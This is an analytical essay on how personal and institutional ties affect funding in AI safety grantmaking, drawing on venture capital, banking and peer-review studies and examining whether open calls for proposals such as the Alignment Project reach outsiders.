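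Venture capital investors judge founders partly because they have little other evidence. Almost half of the venture capital firms surveyed said the founding team was the most important factor in choosing a company, and 17% of early-stage investors used no financial measures. AI safety grantmakers face a similar shortage of evidence.

The survey can't show how much harder it is for a stranger to get funded, because it counts sources only for the deals investors made. If cold approaches were a tenth of all pitches, as they were of deals, strangers would have the same chance as everyone else. If they were four fifths of pitches, everyone else's chance would be 36 times a stranger's. The respondents may also be unusually good or unusually confident investors, since the median respondent reported that their previous fund had been in the top quarter.

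### Investors who choose partners like themselves

Venture capitalists often invest in companies jointly. *The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that investors were more likely to team up if they shared an ethnic, educational or career background. Investments made by these similar partners were less likely to succeed, especially in young companies. After several tests, the paper concluded that the most likely cause was poor decisions after the investment, not a poor choice of company.

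Despite its title, the study measured shared backgrounds, not friendship. The backgrounds were shared between two investors, so the study provides little evidence about an investor who backs a friend's company. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be two grantmakers with similar careers who decide on a grant together.

After they invest, venture capitalists advise on strategy, recruit managers, insist on some control of the board and often replace the founder. Perhaps two investors who think alike are slower to notice that a plan is failing. Karnofsky wanted to support strong leaders with few or no conditions, so AI safety funders make fewer decisions after they give a grant. The main one is whether to renew it. If the finding applies to these funders at all, it probably applies most when a close-knit committee decides on renewals, as with MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants.

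Some familiarity between investors may still be useful. *The effects of prior co‐investments on the performance of venture capitalist syndicates* covers 4,550 American companies that received joint investments between 1980 and 2017. Companies were more likely to succeed if their investors had worked together before, but beyond a certain number of joint deals, additional ones were associated with worse results. Investors learn from a few joint deals how their partners behave under pressure, but after dozens they may stop checking each other's work.

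### Do well-connected funds do better?

Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2007), in *Whom You Know Matters*, found that firms with better connections to other venture capital firms had more successful funds. They counted an investment as successful if the company went public or another company bought it. The figures below come from their 2004 draft of the paper, *Who You Know Matters*, which used American data from 1980 to 2003.

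The researchers treated two firms as connected if they had recently invested in the same company. Their simplest measure divided a firm's number of connections by the largest number possible. If one firm in a group of five is connected to the other four, which have no connections to each other, it scores 1 and they each score 0.25. In another measure, connections to well-connected firms counted for more.

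About 34.2% of the companies in an average fund were successes. A firm one standard deviation better connected, roughly the difference between an average firm and one ahead of 84% of the others, had a success rate about two percentage points higher. In California, with connections measured only among firms there, the difference was about five points. The researchers measured connections over the five years before each fund started, so a fund's later success couldn't have created them. They also adjusted for the firm's experience and past results. But other investors may have sought out firms they could already see were good, and the adjustments might not capture that.

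Founders may have paid for part of this advantage. *Networking as a Barrier to Entry* (2009), by the same three researchers, examined local markets such as biotechnology in Massachusetts. Where established venture firms had invested together one standard deviation more often, about a third fewer new firms entered. Investors also valued companies about 10% lower, or roughly $2.6 million less for the average company, so founders had to give up a larger share for the same money. Hochberg and colleagues thought these low prices might help explain why connected funds did well. Low prices would raise a fund's profits, but they don't explain as easily why more of its companies succeeded.

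Outside firms could enter a market by first inviting one of its established firms into deals in the outsiders' home market. But when an established firm helped an outsider enter, the other established firms invited that firm into fewer deals for up to five years. This happened mainly in markets with few established firms, where punishment is easier to organize. The study did not determine whether the networks also benefited founders in ways that made up for the lower prices.

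### Chance meetings at Harvard

Good founders may know more investors because they are good, which makes it hard to tell how much knowing investors helps. Howell and Nanda (2024), in *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship*, avoided this problem by studying 964 Harvard business students who took part in a competition to present ideas for companies between 2000 and 2015. In the first round, each team spent about 15 minutes with one of roughly 15 panels. Each panel had about six judges, and the number who were venture capitalists varied by chance.

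Each additional venture capitalist on the panel raised a man's chance of later starting a venture-funded company by about 17%, or roughly two percentage points, since about 13% of the men did so. The judges rarely invested in these companies, so the benefit must have come mostly indirectly, such as through introductions to other investors. Judges with other jobs, such as lawyers and executives, had no such effect. Meeting more venture capitalists also didn't make the men more likely to start companies without venture funding, so the judges weren't just making them more eager to become founders.

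This is strong evidence that access affects who gets money, because chance decided who met whom. It doesn't show whether the additional companies deserved the money.

Women gained nothing from meeting more investors, though this estimate is less certain because only about 30 women in the sample went on to raise venture funding. In a follow-up survey, men were nearly twice as likely as women to say they had contacted investors after the competition, and some women were unsure whether doing so was appropriate. Howell and Nanda found no obvious bias in the investors' private scores, which were slightly higher for teams led by women than for those led by men. But they couldn't rule out less visible bias, or that women held back because they expected discrimination.

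Howell and Nanda suggest that such programs should formally arrange introductions, not just bring people together. Mei, the invented lecturer, could likewise leave an AI safety conference without a useful contact if she thought it was rude to email a grantmaker she had met for ten minutes.

### Loan officers in India

The best evidence that closeness can help comes from a bank in India, which Raymond Fisman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikrant Vig studied in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2017). The bank regularly moved loan officers between branches, so whether a borrower got an officer of their own religion or caste did not depend on the borrower.

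Borrowers got more credit and had to put up less collateral when the loan officer came from their own group. They also repaid more reliably, and continued to do so after the officer had moved on. Under the outcome test, their better repayment counts against favoritism, even though the easier terms alone would suggest it.

Loan sizes also became more varied. This fits the idea that officers understood borrowers from their own group better, and so lent much more to some and little to others. If officers had only liked their own group more, they would probably have lent everyone in it a bit more. Fisman and his co-authors concluded that a shared culture probably helped officers get reliable information about borrowers. The NIH committees Danielle Li studied likewise judged quality better when a reviewer knew the subject.

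### Why did closeness help the bank but hurt the investors?

The Indian officers and the American investors both dealt with people from similar backgrounds, so similarity alone can't explain the difference. The main contrast is that the officers resembled their borrowers, while the investors resembled each other. A loan officer who shares a borrower's language and customs can learn things about that borrower, such as whether his account of a bad harvest is plausible. Two investors who went to the same university learn nothing about the company from that fact, and they may lose an independent opinion.

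The value of a tie also depends on how much obligation comes with it. A loan officer who belongs to the same caste as thousands of borrowers doesn't owe each of them a favor. The Spanish professors who judged their own former students had far more reason to be loyal, and they promoted weaker researchers. Ties are most useful when decision-makers learn something about the applicant from them and don't find it painful to say no.

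Financial incentives don't seem to be enough to prevent bad choices. Venture capitalists earn more when their companies succeed, but they still did worse with partners like themselves. Good intentions may be no better protection for a grantmaker whose pay doesn't depend on results.

### Which findings carry over to AI safety?

Researchers could tell good choices from bad ones in these studies only because they had some measure of success. One measure is whether a loan is repaid. Another is whether a company goes public, which requires persuading strangers to buy its shares. Citations are a weaker measure, but they come from thousands of scientists. An AI safety group may have no comparable outside judge, because the people best able to assess its work often know the group, its funder or both.

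Later funding is a poor measure of quality. In the 2004 draft, 66.8% of companies survived their first round of funding, compared with 72.4% if the lead investor was one standard deviation better connected. Some of those companies were probably better, but others may have survived because their investor knew other investors. Supporters of AI safety regranting point to small groups that later won large grants. If the later funders know and trust the earlier ones, connected groups will tend to look successful whether or not their research is good.

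Judges also need feedback to learn what to look for. A loan officer sees whether many loans are repaid, and a medical reviewer has seen which discoveries in her field held up. An AI safety grantmaker can learn in the same way whether a colleague is reliable, but not whether the colleague's line of research will make advanced AI safer. The benefits of closeness should therefore carry over better to judgments about reliability than to those about which research matters. Open Philanthropy's advisers knew MIRI's work well but couldn't settle whether it was important.

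Because AI safety has few funders, any mistake they share does more harm. In the local venture capital markets that Hochberg and colleagues studied, the median market had 15 established firms and nine new ones in a given year, so a founder whom one firm misjudged could try others. In AI safety, one organization provides more than half of the money. The finding that established firms keep others out applies less well to AI safety. Venture firms compete for the same profitable deals and gain by excluding rivals, whereas AI safety funders generally say they want more donors. But a new donor still needs contacts and information that existing funders have, and if she gets these by taking the funders' advice, applicants may not gain a second opinion.

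The field's small size also limits what studies can show. Suppose training programs randomly gave some of their fellows an extra meeting with a grantmaker. If 30% of the other fellows later got a grant, and the meeting had the same proportional effect as an extra investor at Harvard, about 35% of those who had the meeting would get one. A study would need roughly 1,400 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The total of 2,800 is about three times the number of applications the LTFF received in a year. A study could therefore miss a fairly important advantage, so finding no effect wouldn't show that the process was fair.

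The finding that carries over best to AI safety is that access affects who gets funded. Howell and Nanda needed to know only who had met an investor and who had raised money, not which companies were good, so the lack of a market return in AI safety doesn't weaken their result. The science studies also found that applicants with closer ties got better decisions whenever reviewers could see their names. Nothing about AI safety suggests that its grantmakers would be an exception.

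The warning about loyalty probably applies to AI safety grantmaking too. The Spanish study needed publication records to detect the problem, but a professor's reluctance to fail her own student exists whether or not anyone keeps such records. A grantmaker deciding whether to renew a close friend's grant is in much the same position.

The claim that closeness improves decisions overall is much less certain. The committees Li studied made only slightly better decisions overall, even though they judged established fields with relatively clear standards. The Indian loan officers did better, but they could see whether borrowers repaid. These studies show that favoring familiar people isn't necessarily favoritism, but they don't show that doing so has produced better AI safety grants. The closest equivalent to a repayment record would be Coefficient Giving's forecasts of what each grant will achieve,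 which can be checked only for goals due within a few years.

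## Do open calls for proposals bring in outsiders?

Open calls have funded AI safety work by people outside the community's institutions, but no funder seems to have published how many. The best-documented call, run by the UK government, received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, but the organizers didn't say in their announcement how many winners were new to AI safety or had no ties to effective altruists or rationalists.

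In an open call, or request for proposals (RFP), a funder announces what it wants to fund and lets anyone apply. Mei, the hypothetical lecturer in Jakarta, could apply without any contacts. She would still have to hear about the call, see that her work fits the listed topics and persuade whoever read her proposal.

### The 2015 program

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams in 2015, an average of about $190,000 each. Its 2016 annual report, *Making a Difference*, calls this the first global research program aimed at keeping AI safe.

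The institute was close to the EA community, and its members spoke at EA conferences. At least five of the 37 awards went to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for Effective Altruism. But most went to ordinary academics. Francesca Rossi studied how to give machines ethical rules, Peter Asaro worked on who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, and Moshe Vardi was organizing a summit on automation and jobs. Within a year and a half, grantees had published more than 40 academic papers and the grants had paid for 15 workshops.

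So a funder with many friends in the community could run a call that mostly paid people outside it. The broad range of topics helped. Most of the later calls concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a summit on jobs would have had little chance of funding in them.

It's less clear that the program turned academics into safety researchers. One paper it supported was on the Fourier analysis of hash functions, which the institute valued because the method offers formal guarantees of accuracy. That may well be useful for safety, but a computer scientist could have written the paper without thinking about AI risk. A list of winners doesn't show whether an open call recruited people to the field or paid them to describe their existing work in its language.

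### What the later calls have reported

Open Philanthropy held open calls for proposals in 2021 and 2023, and a single open call accounted for most of its 2024 grants for evaluations and benchmarks. It also co-funded a National Science Foundation program on safe machine learning. Such co-funding lets a donor support strangers its own staff don't have time to assess.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was much larger, with about $40 million planned for technical research over five months and more available if the applications were good enough. The first stage of the application was 300 words. Graduate students were eligible, and the request encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

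The table compares the calls with the most information on record. "None found" means that no published figure turned up, though one may exist.

| Call | Date | Money | Applications | Awards | Who judged | Winners new to the field or without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $7.1 million | None found | 37 | None found | At least 5 winners had ties |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | 2025 | About $40 million planned | None found | No total found | Staff | None found |
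| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Closed January 2026 | No fixed total | None found | No total found | Staff, sometimes outside advisers | None found |
| Alignment Project, first round | 2025–26 | £27 million for the whole fund | Over 800 | 60 | Staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board | None found |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project | None found | None found | None found | None found |
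| Coefficient Giving, career programs | 2026 | About $13 million awarded | None found | 28 | Staff | None found |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | 2026, still open | $200,000 to over $200 million per grant | Too early | Too early | Staff | Too early |
| Astralis and Macroscopic, middle powers | Closed October 2026 | About $10 million | Too early | Too early | None found | Too early |

Schmidt Sciences accepted proposals from anywhere in the world for its call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The career call covers work on many causes besides AI. Companies have also funded outside researchers through open calls. After several calls, the Frontier Model Forum gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, including the safety group Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology.

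Known awards from the 2025 technical call went to both insiders and outsiders. Good Ventures records $1.1 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups coded earlier as tied, for projects with outside researchers. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants, according to a university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a grant-search site. These examples are too few to show what share of awards went to each group.

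The strongest claim about newcomers comes from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a post about grantmaking at Coefficient Giving. It describes a grantmaker who funded dozens of research projects, many of them led by people who would otherwise have worked on something else. If that's right, these grants brought in outsiders, as critics want. But "many" is vague, and the claim depends on guessing what the researchers would have done without the money. The post was also written to persuade more people to become grantmakers.

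### Eight hundred applications to the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has released more information. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 after judging each application's relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and team. It then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the winners.

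At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project won funding, whereas the LTFF funded 30% of its applicants in the year to March 2023. Shortlisted applicants had a 59% chance, so most of the selection happened in the first reading. The institute helped them with plans and budgets, and well-connected applicants often get such advice from friends. Strangers got it here too, but only after the institute had turned away about seven in eight applicants.

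The winners work in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The institute highlighted Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect behavior, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the training of AI models more predictable. It also highlighted LawZero, the nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, who was already familiar with AI safety. The institute chose these examples to show the portfolio's range, so they aren't a representative sample.

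The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The sharp drop from 42 countries could have happened without bias. If every applicant had a 7.5% chance, a country with five applicants would have a 68% chance of winning nothing, and one with ten applicants a 46% chance. We would need the number of applicants from each country to tell whether the drop was larger than chance would produce.

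The Alignment Project has some ties to the usual network. Its backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Geoffrey Irving left the institute to lead Resolution, a Coefficient Giving grantee. OpenAI, another backer, said its money would not influence the selection process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Still, under the institute's procedure, applications went through several people, which makes it harder for any one of them to help a friend.

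### How can an open call favor insiders?

A funder can let everyone apply and still give an advantage to people with institutional or personal ties. Some of that advantage arises before anyone writes a proposal.

A funder's choice of topics can favor insiders before anyone applies to an open call. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites and said it would hold three to a higher standard. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of what mattered most. One favorite was testing systems meant to control AIs that might be working against their overseers, and another was experiments on models that pretend to share their developers' goals. Coefficient Giving has since praised Redwood for pioneering both lines of research. A researcher who already worked at Redwood, or talked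 to people there, would have had a head start on a quarter of the favorite topics.

The three topics held to a higher standard were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Someone with an unfamiliar idea would probably have applied under the last topic. Some caution is sensible because most entirely new approaches fail, but Open Philanthropy was supposed to welcome that kind of risk under its hits-based approach to giving.

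The wording of a call may also favor insiders. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, Coefficient Giving said that familiarity with the broad perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's odds, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It listed "reasoning transparency" and being "scope sensitive", which means caring about how large an effect is, among the signs of good judgment. Both phrases are common in the EA community. A political scientist who reasons just as clearly might not know to show it in that way.

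Detailed wording can also help outsiders. The 2025 call linked to a guide with the problems, key papers and example projects for each of its 21 areas. Insiders could have learned most of that from colleagues, so publishing it probably helped outsiders more. The governance call also listed readings. A vague invitation to send "promising ideas" would have used less jargon, but outsiders would have had to guess what the funder wanted.

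Practical terms also affect who can take part. The technical call limited overheads to 10% of a project's direct costs, which suited small nonprofits with low overheads better than the many universities that charge outside funders much more. The call suggested routing the money as a gift, which some universities would treat differently. OpenAI's new fellowship for outside researchers doesn't require academic credentials but does require letters of reference, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley, at a nonprofit that supports safety research. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* accepts applications from people elsewhere but gives priority to those who want to join its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin in person.

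People also have to hear about a call. Open Philanthropy's staff announced the 2025 call on LessWrong, in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*. An EA opportunities board advertised the governance call in *Request for Proposals* and tagged it as a route to more engagement with EA, which might put off people who only want to study export controls. But some calls have been publicized outside these communities. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* publicized a Coefficient Giving call for training and events to the university's researchers, and CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organization, told Canadian scientists about the Alignment Project and a public webinar on how to apply.

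Trainees from one community program may help choose the topics of future calls and give some proposals their first reading. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a Bay Area placement under Jake Mendel, a program officer at the funder, where trainees' tasks include processing incoming proposals and writing a section of a future call. Mendel supervises the trainees, and they are also expected to gather the views of outside experts, so the placement doesn't mean that they decide who gets money.

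In its governance call, the funder told past grantees seeking renewals to contact the person who had handled their most recent grant, who might advise them to skip the form. This is reasonable, because that person already knows the work, and it would help an outsider who had won once as much as anyone else. But it favors past grantees once the funder closes the call, because they can still write to their grantmaker while newcomers can no longer use the form.

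A funder can also scale back a call after people have applied. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting stopped taking applications on February 7, 2026. Less than three weeks later, the organization announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned. That gave outsiders who had spent days on a proposal less reason to answer the next call.

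### Small advantages multiply

Even if each of these advantages is modest, together they could add up to a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 people with ties to the funder and 10,000 equally able people without any. The percentages below are invented.

| Step | People with ties | People without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Work fits one of the topics | 60% | 40% |
| Hears about the call in time | 90% | 30% |
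| Decides to apply | 50% | 40% |
| Wins a grant | 15% | 10% |
| Wins a renewal | 60% | 50% |

About 270 people with ties apply and 41 win, while 480 people without ties apply and 48 win. The funder could truthfully announce that most of its applicants and winners are outsiders, and that insiders who apply are only 1.5 times as likely to win. But an able person with ties is 8.4 times as likely to end up with a grant as one without. After renewals the ratio is about 10, and the two groups receive the same number of second grants.

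In this example, most of the gap comes from who hears about the call. Better judging could reduce the 1.5 to 1, but a person with ties would still be 5.6 times as likely to win. Sending the notice to every statistics department in Indonesia might help Mei more than improving the scoring sheet. The real percentages could be very different.

### Is staff time the limit?

Funders say they can't run more calls or read more proposals mainly because they have too few people to judge them. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy wrote that strong applications to its AI governance call had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but raised the bar, and said it would reject some proposals that it would previously have taken further. In January 2026 the organization, by then renamed, closed the call. It expected to spend more on AI governance that year but wanted more of its staff to look for gaps in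 the field themselves.

The shortage is plausible. If judging each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications took six hours in total, the work would take 4,800 hours, or between two and three people working full-time for a year. Hazell guesses that there are only 30 to 60 full-time AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

The shortage also gives funders a reason to prefer large grants to people they approach directly. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, three quarters of the planned budget of the 2025 technical call. Resolution's $160 million was four times that budget. Grantmakers can't direct money that quickly by reading 300-word summaries from strangers.

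But funders' response to the shortage can hurt outsiders. In the earlier model, a fair grantmaker who raised her bar cut funding for strangers more sharply than for people she knew. A grantmaker who turns from reading proposals to looking for people will usually start with her contacts, and her search will reach outsiders only if those contacts know some. Headhunting can bring in newcomers, as it did with Jacob Tsimerman, but he is a Fields medalist and was probably easier to find than someone like Mei.

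Project Tailwind, which looks for people to start ambitious AI safety organizations, combines the two methods. Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* says the organization expects many of its best leads to come from talent scouts, rewards for referrals, events and its own networking. The public form is for founders whom those efforts miss, and the organization doesn't expect to answer every submission. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists many kinds of useful experience that need no background in AI safety, such as building hardware or running a company. It also strongly recommends that founders first talk to people who may already be working on the problem, so that by launch they will have "built the most relevant connections". That's good advice for any founder, but outsiders have to spend months making connections, which insiders can skip.

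Funders could ease the shortage by hiring outside reviewers, as the Alignment Project did. A referral reward, by contrast, pays people to suggest someone they know. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised $5,000 for a successful referral to a job headhunting founders.

### Were the applications any good?

Staff time matters less if few applications deserve money, and funders' comments on quality are mixed. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before the 2025 call that a lack of grantmakers had held his area back too much over the previous year or two. But he added that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants there were.

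That helps the defenders' case, since a funder can't support good outsiders who don't exist. But a "shovel-ready" project already has a team and a plan, which are much easier to put together with a salary and colleagues in the field. Favaloro was also describing what his colleagues had found through their own search, before they had published a call. People who had never thought of applying would not have had a project ready to find.

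Applicants to the governance call seem to have been better than Open Philanthropy expected, and the career call surprised its organizers too. Coefficient Giving reported in 2026 that the quantity and quality of applications for career programs had led it to fund far more than planned. Neither call provides much evidence about unconnected technical researchers, and a funder has little to gain by announcing that its applicants were weak. Still, both suggest that funders can miss demand until they invite applications. Open Philanthropy said that the 2025 technical call was partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was. The results would be worth publishing even if they were disappointing.

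### What should a test compare?

To test whether open calls bring in outsiders, researchers have to start with people who might have applied, because comparing only winners would miss everyone who never heard of the call. They could draw a random sample from a fixed list, such as everyone who published on machine learning or statistics in the past three years, and record each person's institutional ties, personal ties to the grantmakers and earlier work on AI safety before the call opened. They could then track the sample through each step to see where people without ties dropped out.

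A funder could check whether the judges were fair by having outsiders rescore the proposals with the names removed, or by comparing the weakest winners from each group, as described earlier. Few calls are large enough to provide many weak winners to compare, though.

A study could instead compare newcomers whose proposals narrowly won with those whose proposals narrowly lost. It would measure what share of each group was still working on AI safety two years after the winners' grants ended, to learn whether calls recruit people or only relabel their work. If the shares were similar, the call had probably paid people for what they would have done anyway.

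Comparing the 60 winners and 41 losers on the Alignment Project's shortlist could help test whether funding keeps newcomers in the field. Suppose half of each group were newcomers, and 70% of the newcomers who won stayed in the field, compared with 45% of those who lost. The difference would be about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding a second round of the same size with the same results would raise that to about 2.5. Some of the losers may have found money elsewhere, which would make the call look less effective than it was.

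A funder could compare its open calls with its headhunting. For the grants it made in one year, it could report what share of the grantees from each method had no ties to the network just before their first grant, and how many staff hours each method took. Coefficient Giving has the records to do this for 2025, the year of its large technical call. If headhunting found as many outsiders per staff hour as open calls, moving staff away from the calls would be easier to defend.

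The Alignment Project has published the full list of its 60 awards, so anyone could check the winners' ties to the AI safety community without the funder's help. Coding the awards by the procedure used earlier for the twenty large grants would take a few days and give the first estimate of how many winners of a large AI safety call had such ties.
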